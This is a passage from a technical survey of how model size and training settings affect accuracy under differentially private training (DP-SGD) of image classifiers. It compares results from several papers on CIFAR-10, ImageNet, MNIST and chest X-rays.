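Two networks are also too few to isolate the effect of size. ResNet-50 is deeper than ResNet-18 and uses a different kind of block. ResNet-18 stacks pairs of ordinary convolutions, while ResNet-50 uses "bottleneck" blocks, which reduce the number of channels, apply a convolution and then increase the number again. ResNet-50's last layer of features also has 2,048 values instead of 512. Any of these differences, not only the number of weights, could affect how much accuracy a network loses to clipping and noise.

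### Small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10

In an appendix, Kurakin and colleagues varied the size of the 551,000-weight CIFAR-10 network, which has three blocks of two convolutional layers each. They changed the number of channels, the number of layers per block or the number of blocks, one at a time. They trained the resulting seven networks for 100 passes with batches of 500 at ε = 1.20, 3.45 and 47.41, tuning the learning rate each time and averaging three runs.

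Without differential privacy, accuracy rose with complexity. As the noise increased, the differences in accuracy shrank. Among networks that differed in channels or in layers per block, the simplest was the most accurate at the strongest noise. Kurakin and colleagues do not report the same reversal for the number of blocks. In this design, though, removing the third block raises the total number of weights from about 551,000 to about 591,000, because each block ends by shrinking the image, and without the third block the fully connected layer that follows has a larger input.

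Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, had already tested a smaller version of the same network. They halved the channels and removed the last convolutional layer, which left 168,000 weights. At ε = 3, the small version averaged 60.7% accuracy over five runs, and the original averaged 59.2%. The difference is much larger than the variation between runs, which was at most 0.3 points.

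Kurakin and colleagues cite this result as agreeing with theirs. Tramèr and Boneh drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it, under the heading "Smaller models are not easier to train privately". They were asking why private networks did worse than simple classifiers built on a ScatterNet, a fixed set of wavelet filters that extracts edges and textures without training. A linear classifier on ScatterNet features has 155,000 weights and reached 67.0% at ε = 3, 7.8 points above the convolutional network. Shrinking the convolutional network to about the same size closed only 1.5 points of that gap. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the linear classifier was more accurate than the convolutional network despite having more weights, about 40,000 against 26,000.

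Tramèr and Boneh instead attribute the result to slow learning. With noisy gradients, the best learning rate was about a tenth of the best rate without noise, since small steps let the noise average out. At that low rate, each model followed nearly the same learning curve with noise as without it. The ScatterNet models did better because they learn quickly even with small steps, while a network that has to learn its own features needs more steps than the privacy budget allows. More data allows more steps, and they found that convolutional networks needed about ten times as many private images to overtake the ScatterNet models. Ding and colleagues later used the importance of good features as a starting point for their theory.

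This explanation predicts that a larger network should do no worse than a smaller one if it learns as fast, while the argument from the length of the noise does not. It does not rule out a penalty for size, however. Tramèr and Boneh also tried a classifier with more than 10 million random features, but dropped it because they found that its high dimension harmed private learning.

The 551,000-weight network reaches 80.0% without privacy, so its gap at ε = 3 is 20.8 points. Tramèr and Boneh do not report the 168,000-weight network's accuracy without privacy, so its gap is unknown, and their size comparison covers only private accuracy.

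### A claimed loss of generalisation

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Model Size on Differential Private Classification*, trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, both without privacy and at ε = 5. They report that both networks reached about 98% accuracy on the training images in either case. The two also did equally well on the test images without privacy, but with privacy ResNet-50 had a median test accuracy of 77.0%, against 84.5% for ResNet-18. Since the large model fits the training data as well as the small one, Shen and colleagues conclude that noise harms a large model by making it generalise badly.

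These figures are hard to reconcile with other work. Tramèr and Boneh found that all their private models underfit the training data, as one would expect, since a model that barely depends on any single image has trouble memorising its training set. The test accuracies are also high compared with other results. *SmoothNets* (2022) reports 73.5% at ε = 7.0 as the best CIFAR-10 result from changing the architecture for private training. Shen and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 beat that by 11 points at a smaller ε.

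The paper gives no batch size, clipping norm, noise multiplier or number of steps, so readers cannot recompute ε. Its δ of 10⁻⁴ is five times the conventional limit of 1/N for CIFAR-10. To get the reported accuracies, Shen and colleagues also took the features from the last hidden layer of each private network and trained a new classifier on them with ordinary, noiseless SGD. This uses the sensitive images a second time, and unless the features contain enough noise, the final classifier falls outside the ε = 5 guarantee. Their proposed algorithm does add noise to the features, but it is unclear from the paper whether the plain ResNet results include that step. Training with far less noise than ε = 5 requires would explain both the 98% and the high test scores.

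Even at face value, the results fit the proposed explanation poorly. When Shen and colleagues kept only the 512 most useful of ResNet-50's 2,048 features, its median accuracy rose to 85.7%, slightly above ResNet-18's, although DP-SGD had added noise to every weight in the larger network. The problem in this experiment therefore seems to lie in the final classifier rather than in the size of the rest of the network.

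Their theory concerns a different situation. It adds noise directly to data points with p features, drawn from two bell-shaped clusters, and separates the clusters with a linear rule. With n examples, and leaving out terms that vanish as p grows, the probability of error is at most

1 − Φ( Γ / (2√(4p/n + Γ)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Γ measures how far apart the clusters are relative to the noise. Γ stays below (ε / ln(1/δ))² however many features there are, so the bound approaches one half as p/n grows. Shen and colleagues read this as proof that the classifier ends up guessing at random. It is an upper limit on the error, however, and a limit of 50% is compatible with a much better classifier. At their own budget of ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁴, Γ is below 0.3 and the bound never falls under 39%, even for very small p. It cannot account for a difference between 77.0% and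 84.5% accuracy.

They also report a smaller test on MNIST, in which widening a convolutional network from about 26,000 to 52,000 weights lowered private accuracy by 5 points. In Bombari and Mondelli's tuned MNIST runs, private accuracy rose with size over this range. A drop this large from doubling the network is more likely due to the training settings than to a general effect of size.

### Architectures chosen with privacy in mind

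Bao, Bauer and Bindschaedler (2022) argued in *On the Importance of Architecture and Feature Selection* that an engineer who picks the architecture that is best without privacy, and then switches to DP-SGD, may end up with a needlessly large and inaccurate model. For each task, they searched for one architecture based on accuracy without privacy and another while accounting for the noise DP-SGD adds. They then trained both architectures with and without privacy, using a nearly optimal learning rate for each.

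The search that considered privacy always produced a smaller network with higher private accuracy. Results for four pairs are below, with the gaps calculated. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Task and type of network | ε | Weights | Without privacy | Private | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4.87 | 1,820,330 | 67.54% | 47.76% | 19.78 points |
| | | 246,554 | 61.46% | 50.22% | 11.24 points |
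| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 2.34 | 636,938 | 57.14% | 40.12% | 17.02 points |
| | | 19,914 | 45.36% | 43.66% | 1.70 points |
| SVHN, convolutional | 5.38 | 1,817,930 | 91.68% | 82.72% | 8.96 points |
| | | 600,522 | 90.90% | 84.72% | 6.18 points |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4.39 | 197,130 | 99.42% | 96.88% | 2.54 points |
| | | 56,970 | 99.38% | 97.86% | 1.52 points |

The gaps differ much more than the private accuracies. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks are only 3.5 points apart when trained privately, but their gaps are 17.0 and 1.7 points, mostly because the small network has low accuracy even without privacy.

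This is good evidence that the best architecture changes under privacy. It is weaker evidence about size, because the selection method favours the smaller network in each pair. A search for private accuracy should find a more accurate private network than a search that ignores it. In the study's MNIST results, the network with 197,130 weights did better than LeNet-5, a classic network with 61,706 weights, by 96.88% to 96.30% at ε = 4.39 and by 96.61% to 95.90% at ε = 2.98. Bao and colleagues say that the reduction in weights did not by itself predict the gain in accuracy, and that noise hurt deep networks more than wide ones with the same number of weights.

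They also measured how much more training data a larger network needed. They took two fully connected networks for MNIST, a simple one with a single hidden layer of 128 units and a complex one with hidden layers of 2,048, 256 and 64 units. They trained each to 85% validation accuracy and recorded the ε at that point. To reach that accuracy at ε = 1, the simple network needed 13,574 training examples and the complex one needed 19,145, or 41% more. With about 500,000 examples or more, the two networks needed practically the same ε.

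Both networks used the same batch size and other settings apart from the learning rate, so a higher ε for the same amount of data can only come from more training steps. The experiment therefore measures how much longer the complex network takes to reach 85% accuracy, which fits Tramèr and Boneh's account of slow learning. It covers only the early part of training, since networks of this kind go well beyond 85% on MNIST, and a network that starts slowly may still finish ahead. The agreement at 500,000 examples should also be read cautiously, because the study had only 60,000 MNIST training images and Bao and colleagues drew larger sets by sampling with replacement. The extra examples are copies, which lower the calculated ε without adding information or real protection.

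Bao and colleagues define the crossover ε as the privacy budget at which the accuracy ranking of two architectures reverses. For the fully connected pairs on four image datasets, it was around 10⁴, far too large for a useful privacy guarantee, so the smaller network was the better choice at every realistic budget. The crossover was much lower for other pairs. On MNIST, a convolutional network became more accurate than logistic regression between ε = 0.25 and 0.5 and remained so at looser budgets. A more complex model can therefore be more accurate even under strong privacy if its structure suits the task.

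### ResNets on chest X-rays

Lange, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy in Practice*, compared ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 at detecting COVID-19 in 9,040 chest X-rays, about 60% of them from healthy people, and repeated the comparison on MNIST. They used both ReLU and tanh activations. Papernot and colleagues had found tanh better for private training because it tends to produce smaller gradients, which clipping shrinks less.

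With ReLU and no pre-training, model size seemed to make a large difference. On MNIST at ε = 10, ResNet-18 reached 95.9% and ResNet-50 only 16.0%. On the X-rays at the same ε, ResNet-18 reached 71.2%, while ResNet-50 identified no COVID-19 cases correctly. With tanh, most of the difference between the two networks at ε = 10 disappeared.

| Trained from scratch with tanh | Without privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
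|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, ResNet-18 | 85.1% | 71.8% | 71.5% | 68.0% |
| X-rays, ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 99.2% | 95.1% | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| MNIST, ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 93.3% | 85.0% | 27.6% |

On MNIST the larger network still did worse, and far worse at the tightest budget. On the X-rays the two networks were practically tied under privacy. The X-ray test set has only about 1,350 images, so each accuracy has a sampling error of over a point, and Lange and colleagues used a single random seed. At ε = 10, the larger network, ResNet-50, lost less accuracy to privacy on the X-rays than the smaller one (6.5 points against 13.3), but only because it was less accurate without privacy.

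Lange and colleagues write that they "could not fully confirm" that larger models do worse, referring to the results at ε = 0.1, where the best model on each dataset was a pre-trained ResNet-50. In their X-ray comparison, they also trained ResNet-18 with batches of 16 and ResNet-50 with batches of 8. They describe one learning-rate schedule for both, so the larger network may have had a disadvantage unrelated to its size.

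### Short training and small batches

All these experiments used training settings that later work found to be poor for DP-SGD, and Kurakin and colleagues' results show how much such settings affect accuracy. When they trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet for longer, raising the noise to keep ε fixed, accuracy rose from about 4% after 10 passes to 7.6% after 90 at ε = 4.57, and from about 11% to 17.8% at ε = 71.5. In another set of runs from scratch, with batches of 4,096 and ε = 10, accuracy was 12.0% after 10 passes and 20.6% after 70.

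In the size comparison, ResNet-18 had reached 6.9% accuracy at the looser budget of ε = 13.2. Larger batches and longer training therefore tripled its accuracy, a gain of 13.7 points, while the two architectures had differed by 1.9 points. Kurakin and colleagues did not repeat these runs with ResNet-50, so they could not tell whether it would have matched ResNet-18.

The effect of batch size depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh saw almost identical learning curves for batches from 512 to 4,096 when they kept the number of passes fixed and scaled the learning rate with the batch size. On ImageNet, a batch of 1,024 is less than a thousandth of the data, and at that sampling rate the noise multiplier cannot be lowered much without a large loss of privacy. Halving it from 0.56 to 0.28 raised ε from 4.6 to 71. A bigger batch spreads nearly the same noise over more images, which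 makes each step more accurate with little loss of privacy.

Bao and colleagues used batches of 100 and 200 in their MNIST comparison with LeNet-5. Their best private convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 50.2% accuracy at ε = 4.87, well below the 59.2% that Tramèr and Boneh's larger network had reached at ε = 3. The early studies thus ranked networks that were all far from their best private accuracy. When De and colleagues improved the training settings, they found that larger networks could do better under privacy.

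## Comparisons from scratch after the training recipe was improved

De and colleagues first found the same pattern as the early studies. Among Wide-ResNets trained privately on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, networks deeper than WRN-16-4 were less accurate on both the training and the validation images. After they changed the training method while keeping the same privacy budget, the deeper networks were more accurate. Their best model, the 40-layer WRN-40-4, reached 81.4% at ε = 8. The best earlier result without extra data was 71.7% at ε = 7.5, from a nine-layer residual network.

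### Five changes to the training

De and colleagues added the changes to a WRN-40-4 one at a time, always at ε = 8, to measure the effect of each. They trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, kept 5,000 for validation, and tuned the learning rate and the noise multiplier.

| Each row adds to the one above | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation, batches of 256 | 51.2% | 50.8% |
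| Group normalisation | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 73.4% | 70.0% |
| Weight standardisation | 74.7% | 71.2% |
| 16 augmentations per image | 79.4% | 78.4% |
| Parameter averaging | 81.5% | 79.7% |

Group normalisation made the biggest difference. Without normalisation, signals can grow or fade as they pass through 40 layers, and training starts badly. Group normalisation prevents this by rescaling groups of channels within each image. Weight standardisation similarly shifts and rescales the weights that feed each output channel so that they have zero mean and a fixed variance.

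Larger batches help, as before, by spreading the noise over more images.

The fourth change is new to private training. Image classifiers usually learn from randomly altered copies of each image, such as crops and mirror images. With one random copy per image, this lowered private accuracy. De and colleagues think the reason is that random alterations make the gradient more variable, so training needs more steps. Using 16 copies as separate examples would reduce the variability, but each copy would then have its own clipped gradient, and the privacy cost would rise with the number of copies. They instead average the gradients of all K copies of an image and clip the average:

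clip( (1/K) · Σⱼ gᵢⱼ ),

where gᵢⱼ is the gradient of copy j of image i. The image still contributes at most C to the sum, so ε does not change. They call K the augmentation multiplicity. The price is computation, which grows in proportion to K.

Parameter averaging uses a running average of the weights from training as the final model, which smooths out some of the noise. It does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the privacy accounting already assumes that an attacker sees the weights after every step.

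Even the final network misclassified almost a fifth of its training images. De and colleagues therefore removed weight decay and dropout, which are meant to prevent overfitting, and looked for methods that fit the training data in fewer steps.

### Depth and the privacy budget

To find out why deep networks did worse at first, De and colleagues trained Wide-ResNets with 16 to 100 layers up to a privacy budget of ε = 64. A budget that loose gives no meaningful protection, but it let them watch accuracy change as ε grew during a single long run. They fixed σ at 2 and used batches of 4,096.

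Without augmentation, the deeper networks learned more slowly at first. WRN-16-4 was ahead of all of them at small ε, and some overtook it only late in the run. With 16 augmentations per image, WRN-40-4 was already well ahead of WRN-16-4 at ε = 8, and a much deeper network was best by the end of the run. A single augmentation per image did not speed up the deep networks this way, so the benefit comes from averaging over several augmented copies of each image.

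These curves show why faster learning helps deep networks most. A deep network needs more steps before its extra layers improve accuracy, and if each step achieves more, the network reaches that point at a smaller ε. This supports Tramèr and Boneh's view that slow learning, not parameter count, limits private networks.

The runs serve as a diagnostic but do not give a fair comparison at each ε. The best noise level changes with the privacy budget, so a model partway through a run planned for ε = 64 is not the best model one could train for ε = 8. For their main results, De and colleagues tuned the noise and learning rate separately at every ε and took the median test accuracy of five runs.

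| ε | WRN-16-4 | WRN-40-4 | Lead of the deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 56.4% | −0.4 points |
| 2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 69.2% | 70.7% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 71.9% | 73.5% | 1.6 |
| 6 | 77.0% | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 79.5% | 81.4% | 1.9 |

The shallower network was more accurate at ε = 1, but only by 0.4 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs (0.6). From ε = 2 upwards the deeper network was more accurate, and its lead grew as ε increased. The crossover ε, as Bao, Bauer and Bindschaedler call it, therefore lies between 1 and 2 for this pair. For Kurakin and colleagues' two ResNets on ImageNet, it was above 10⁷.

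At ε = 1 both Wide-ResNets were still behind Tramèr and Boneh's classifier on handcrafted features, which needs few updates and reached 60.3%.

WRN-40-4 was trained with batches of 16,384 and 32 augmentations, and WRN-16-4 with batches of 4,096 and 16 augmentations. At ε = 8, the deeper network's run involved about 6.5 times as many gradient computations, each requiring more compute, which may account for some of its 1.9-point lead. However, WRN-40-4 was also ahead at ε = 8 in the diagnostic runs, which used the same batch size and number of augmentations for every depth.

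These results are evidence against the idea that the length of the noise vector decides accuracy. WRN-16-4 has about 2.7 million weights and WRN-40-4 about 8.9 million. With the settings used at ε = 8, the noise in one update has a length of about 1.2C in the smaller network and 1.7C in the larger one. The larger network was more accurate despite the longer noise vector and fewer training steps (2,000 against 2,468).

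### ImageNet and cheaper tuning

De and colleagues used the same methods to train an NF-ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet and reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8. Kurakin and colleagues' ResNet-50 had reached 5.0% at the looser budget of ε = 13.2. A 50-layer network can therefore learn far more under privacy than the early comparison suggested. De and colleagues did not train a smaller network the same way, so their ImageNet result does not show which size is best. They could run only a small search over the learning rate and noise, with one random seed.

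The compute such runs require is a serious obstacle to comparing model sizes. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022) report in *TAN Without a Burn* that reproducing the ImageNet run takes four days on 32 A100 graphics processors. They found a way to choose the settings with about 1/128 of the compute.

The method works because the noise in each weight's update has standard deviation σC/B. If B and σ both shrink by a factor of 128 and the number of steps stays the same, each step adds as much noise as before but processes 128 times fewer images. On ImageNet, Sander and colleagues replaced batches of 16,384 and σ = 2.5 with batches of 128 and σ ≈ 0.02. The small run approximates the training behaviour of the private run but provides no useful privacy. An experimenter can use small runs to compare learning rates, augmentations or architectures, then use the best settings in one full-size private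 run.

This works only if the small-batch runs accurately imitate the large-batch ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy hardly changed when B and σ shrank together. On ImageNet, smaller batches did slightly better, but the difference was linear in the logarithm of the batch size, so Sander and colleagues could extrapolate from small batches to large ones.

They also found a simple approximation for ε. Let q be the sampling rate and T the number of steps, and define

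η² = q²T / (2σ²).

(This η is a signal-to-noise ratio, not the learning rate.) When σ is above about 2,

ε ≈ η² + 2η·√log(1/δ).

TAN, the "total amount of noise", is 1/η. For the reference ImageNet settings, the formula gives ε = 8.26 and the full accountant gives ε = 8.00. Because η depends on q/σ, raising the batch size and σ in proportion leaves ε unchanged as long as σ stays above about 2. Below that, the formula fails and the true ε rises steeply.

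That steep rise explains why large batches help in practice, even though the batch size cancelled out of the noise-to-gradient ratio in the theory. The cancellation holds only when σ is large enough. Sander and colleagues conclude that σ between 2 and 4 is usually best, since going higher mostly adds computation. De and colleagues, however, found that WRN-16-4's accuracy kept rising up to their largest batch size, 16,384.

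When Sander and colleagues ran De and colleagues' ImageNet recipe, it reached 30.2% accuracy. They raised this to 36.1% with a better learning rate, faster-moving parameter averaging and milder augmentations with eight copies per image. They then reached 39.2% by also doubling the batch size to 32,768 and cutting the steps from 72,000 to 18,000. All three results are at ε = 8.

The architecture was NF-ResNet-50 throughout, so nine points came from training settings alone, far more than the 1.9-point gap between Kurakin and colleagues' two networks.

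Among the architectures that Sander and colleagues tried in simulation, NF-ResNet-50 did best, ordinary ResNets came next, and ViTs did worst. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels are related. A ViT has to learn these from the data, and may run out of privacy budget before it has learned much else. The ranking fits the learning-speed explanation, but it compares architecture families, not sizes within one family.

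### Which gains hold up

Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, repeated the experiments behind eleven methods whose papers claimed record results. Their results were consistent with all eleven papers in the original settings. When they changed the dataset, architecture or privacy budget, the improvement held fully for only seven of the eleven methods.

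Bao and Bindschaedler tested De and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-16-4 that already used group normalisation and batches of 4,096. The method was among those that still helped at ε = 8, but it helped less at smaller values of ε.

| ε | Baseline | With De and colleagues' method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32.2% | 32.4% | 0.2 points |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 49.0% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 52.8% | 56.1% | 3.3 |
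| 8 | 71.7% | 77.8% | 6.1 |

At ε = 0.1, the gain is well within the variation between runs. If deep networks caught up because of this method, there is little reason to expect them to catch up at very tight privacy budgets.

Sander and colleagues also changed the network, and the benefit of this change depended less on the privacy budget. A ResNet layer normally applies a convolution, then normalisation, then the activation function. They swapped the last two. In Bao and Bindschaedler's tests, the best version of this swap beat the usual order by 8.3 points at ε = 8, 9.9 at ε = 1 and 6.9 at ε = 0.1. An early study that kept the usual order could therefore have lost several points for a reason unrelated to model size.

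A third method, ScaleNorm, which adds a further normalisation layer after each residual block, gave less consistent gains. Shortly after De and colleagues' paper appeared, Klause and colleagues combined ScaleNorm with that paper's techniques and reported 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, 1.1 points above the WRN-40-4 result. Bao and Bindschaedler found that ScaleNorm raised the accuracy of a plain WRN-16-4 by about a point, lowered it by about a point with the best layer order, and made almost no difference once the network used several augmentations per image.

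Bao and Bindschaedler also measured how much accuracy varies with the random seed, training a WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds at each budget. At ε = 8 the accuracies ranged from 64.1% to 68.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. At ε = 1 the range was 5.5 points, compared with 3.6 points without privacy. A difference of one or two points between single runs is therefore weak evidence of any effect, including that of size. The 1.9-point lead De and colleagues found at ε = 8 comes from five runs per network, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

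These tests confirm that the improved training works, but they all used WRN-16-4, so they are not an independent check that a deeper network does better with it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best results from scratch have changed little since 2022. *DP-MicroAdam*, a 2025 paper on a private optimiser that adapts its step sizes, still treats Sander and colleagues' 39.2% as the best ImageNet accuracy at ε = 8. It reports an accuracy slightly below that record but above De and colleagues' 32.4%. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-16-4, the new optimiser beats DP-SGD at every budget tested except ε = 2.

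On CIFAR-10, Bao and Bindschaedler list Klause and colleagues' 82.5% as the highest accuracy at ε = 8 without pre-training. In Bao and Bindschaedler's own runs, a WRN-16-4 reached 79.8% with DP-Mix, which also blends augmented copies of the same image. De and colleagues reported 79.5% for the same network and 81.4% for the larger WRN-40-4. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) tests a method that updates only some of the weights at each step, and reports a best CIFAR-10 accuracy of 72.8%.

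*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, against 56.4% for De and colleagues' WRN-40-4. Its privacy guarantee is weaker, though, because it protects the images but not their labels. DP-SGD protects both, so the two values of ε are not equivalent.

Some recent progress at tight privacy budgets has come from small networks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Initialization*, split private training into two phases. The first looks for a flat region of the loss surface, and the second runs ordinary DP-SGD from there. Noise does less harm where the loss curves less, as the quadratic example in the theory section showed. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, the method raised the accuracy of a small convolutional network designed for private training by more than 6 points. The result suggests that curvature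 matters in practice, but it does not show how curvature changes with model size.

The leading results come from networks of modest size. WRN-40-4 has about 9 million weights, and NF-ResNet-50 has about 26 million, roughly as many as an ordinary ResNet-50. None of these studies has shown whether a network several times larger would do better or worse when trained from scratch.

### Tuning networks of different widths

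De and colleagues varied depth, whereas Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) studied width in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*. They asked how to choose the learning rate for a wide network after tuning it only on a narrow one.

In training without privacy, the maximal update parametrisation (μP) allows the best learning rate for a narrow network to work for a wide one too. It sets the starting weights and each layer's learning rate according to width, so that the signals inside the network, and the changes one training step makes to them, stay about the same size as width grows. Wang and colleagues show that this rule fails when privacy noise is added, and they derive a replacement, DP-μP.

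The weights of a layer with n inputs and m outputs form a matrix. The effect of an update to this matrix on the next layer depends on the update's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch an incoming signal.

1. In a fully connected layer, one image's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the errors passed back from its outputs. It has rank 1, meaning that it acts along a single direction. Its spectral norm equals its length, which clipping fixes whatever the width.
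2. If the gradients of different images point in sufficiently similar directions, their average also has a spectral norm that does not grow with width.
3. The noise is a matrix of independent random numbers. It has full rank, so it acts in every direction, and its spectral norm is about (σ/B)·(√n + √m).
4. Dividing the noise by the signal gives a ratio of order (σ√D/B)·(√n + √m), where 1/√D is the clipping norm of this layer. (Each layer has its own clipping norm here, whereas standard DP-SGD clips the whole gradient at once.)

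A layer four times as wide therefore has twice the noise-to-signal ratio. This ratio grows more slowly than the total length of the noise, which is proportional to n in a square layer of width n because the layer has n² weights. Widening such a layer from 256 to 8,192 makes the noise 32 times as long but raises the noise's spectral norm only 5.7 times.

When noise dominates the update, the usual μP rule adjusts the learning rate to the size of the noise. The total update then has the right size, but the signal in it shrinks as 1/√width. Changing the learning rate can't fix this, because it scales signal and noise equally. Narrow and wide networks behave alike only if they also have the same noise-to-signal ratio in every layer.

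DP-μP does this by changing the noise and the clipping. The experimenter computes the σ that the wide network needs for its privacy budget, then solves a set of equations to get a larger σ for the narrow network and a clipping norm for each layer of the wide one. A search on the narrow network finds the best learning rate, and a formula converts it into a learning rate for each layer of the wide network.

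The second step of the derivation is an assumption, and the paper's test of it is weak. Wang and colleagues measured the spectral norm of average gradients that included the privacy noise. With DP-SGD, the norm halved whenever the batch size doubled, as expected for noise. The measurements therefore confirm the formula for the noise but are little evidence of whether the images' gradients align. The first step is also less exact for a ViT, where one image's gradient sums contributions from many patches and can have a rank above 1.

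The experiments still show clearly that the best learning rate depends on width. Wang and colleagues trained a five-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD and searched for the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy at each width. The table gives the base-2 logarithm of that learning rate, averaged over five seeds.

| Width | Standard DP-SGD | DP-μP |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | −1.50 | −3.55 |
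| 512 | −1.70 | −3.60 |
| 1,024 | −2.25 | −3.25 |
| 2,048 | −2.85 | −3.15 |
| 4,096 | −3.45 | −2.90 |
| 8,192 | −4.00 | −2.90 |

When width increased 32-fold, the best learning rate for standard DP-SGD fell from about 0.35 to 0.06. This is a factor of 5.7, the square root of 32, as the theory predicts. With DP-μP, the best learning rate rose by a factor of about 1.6, so it still depends on width, but much less.

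The learning rate tuned for the narrowest network would therefore be almost six times too high for the widest, so sharing settings between sizes would make a comparison unfair. Kurakin and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning each network separately.

At a width of 8,192 and ε = 2, standard DP-SGD reached 41.16% and DP-μP reached 41.77%. The small difference is expected, because the standard network had its own learning-rate search at that width. DP-μP's main advantage is avoiding this compute-heavy search. Both accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, where De and colleagues' WRN-40-4 reached 65.9% at the same ε. The widest ViTs also had low accuracies, from 30% to 37% depending on the optimiser.

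Wang and colleagues also write that "larger ViTs consistently achieve lower training loss" when the noise-to-signal condition holds. This may not show that size itself helps under privacy, because the condition gives narrower networks more noise. In the paper's worked example, a fully connected network of width 8,192 needs σ ≈ 1 for ε = 2, while its stand-in of width 128 trains with σ ≈ 6.9. By Sander and colleagues' formula, the narrow network's ε is about 0.2. For the ViTs, with widths from 192 to 960, matching the noise-to-signal ratio would require up to 2.2 times as much noise in the narrowest network.

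The stated budget of ε = 2 applies to the wide target model. The narrower ViTs in the loss curves therefore had a stricter guarantee, and might have done better with only the noise that ε = 2 requires. The comparison of 41.16% with 41.77% does not have this problem, because both networks have the same width and budget. But Wang and colleagues give final accuracies only for the largest width, so their results do not show whether private accuracy rises with width at a fixed ε.

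DP-μP does not cover depth. Noise accumulates from layer to layer and tends to upset the balance the method depends on, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether any rule could restore it. De and colleagues' results show that a 40-layer network can beat a 16-layer one when each is tuned separately, but no rule yet predicts the deeper network's settings from those of the shallower one.

### Private accuracy and the gap

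None of these studies reports the accuracy cost at several sizes with matching non-private runs. De and colleagues give private accuracy for two depths, and Wang and colleagues give it for one width. Sander and colleagues chose their settings to maximise private accuracy on one ImageNet network. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a non-private accuracy of 76.8% for NF-ResNet-50. Measured against that figure, the gap on ImageNet fell from 44.4 points to 37.6 as private accuracy rose from 32.4% to 39.2%, but no smaller or larger network is available for comparison.

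Other papers report a gap for a single set-up. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) lets the noise in one step partly cancel the noise in others, and uses public images to estimate the curvature of the loss. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 from 64.0% to 69.9%. The same set-up reached 84.1% without privacy, so the gap fell from about 20 points to 14.

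De and colleagues quote non-private accuracies of more than 94% for WRN-16-4 and more than 95% for the deeper WRN-40-4, which allows a rough comparison of the two Wide-ResNets. If 94% and 95% are used as baselines, the gaps at ε = 8 are 14.5 points for WRN-16-4 and 13.6 for WRN-40-4. At ε = 1 they are 37.2 and 38.6 points. The deeper network would then lose slightly less accuracy to privacy at the loose budget and slightly more at the tight one.

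The differences are too small to be reliable when the baselines are this approximate. If the true baselines were 94.1% and 95.9%, the gaps at ε = 8 would be almost equal, at 14.6 and 14.5 points. The baselines also come from networks with batch normalisation and a different training method. In Bao and Bindschaedler's 500-seed experiment, WRN-16-4 averaged only 77.6% without privacy and 66.6% at ε = 8, a gap of 11 points. That is smaller than De and colleagues' gap for the same architecture, although the private accuracy is 13 points lower.

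## Private fine-tuning of pre-trained models of different sizes

Private fine-tuning starts from a network already trained, without privacy, on images treated as public. DP-SGD then adapts the network to the sensitive images, and the privacy guarantee covers only those. Researchers have fine-tuned networks with hundreds of millions of weights this way, far larger than the networks compared in private training from scratch, and the larger ones have usually been more accurate. Whether they also lose less accuracy to privacy depends on the baseline used to measure the loss.

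### ImageNet after pre-training on JFT

JFT-300M and JFT-4B are internal Google collections of about 300 million and 4 billion labelled images. In *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2022), Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues removed near-copies of ImageNet images from both collections and pre-trained several networks on what remained. They then fine-tuned the networks privately on ImageNet at ε = 10. Their ViTs are Base, Large and Huge, with roughly 86, 307 and 632 million weights. Their ResNets are four times the usual width.

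The private runs used batches of about a million images, most of ImageNet's training set, so ten passes through the data amounted to only about 12 updates. The optimiser was LAMB, which adapts the step size for each weight and each layer. The table shows results for training all layers, with gaps measured against two non-private baselines. The "best" baseline uses batches of 512 images, and the other uses the same million-image batches as the private run.

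| Model | Private, ε = 10 | Best without privacy | Gap | Without privacy, same batch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x4 | 70.1% | 85.3% | 15.2 points | 72.6% | 2.5 points |
| ResNet-152x4 | 72.9% | 87.1% | 14.2 | 77.0% | 4.1 |
| ViT-Base | 71.1% | 84.8% | 13.7 | 73.1% | 2.0 |
| ViT-Large | 77.4% | 87.2% | 9.8 | 79.6% | 2.2 |
| ViT-Huge | 80.1% | 88.2% | 8.1 | 81.5% | 1.4 |
| ViT-Huge, JFT-4B | 81.0% | 88.7% | 7.7 | 82.5% | 1.5 |

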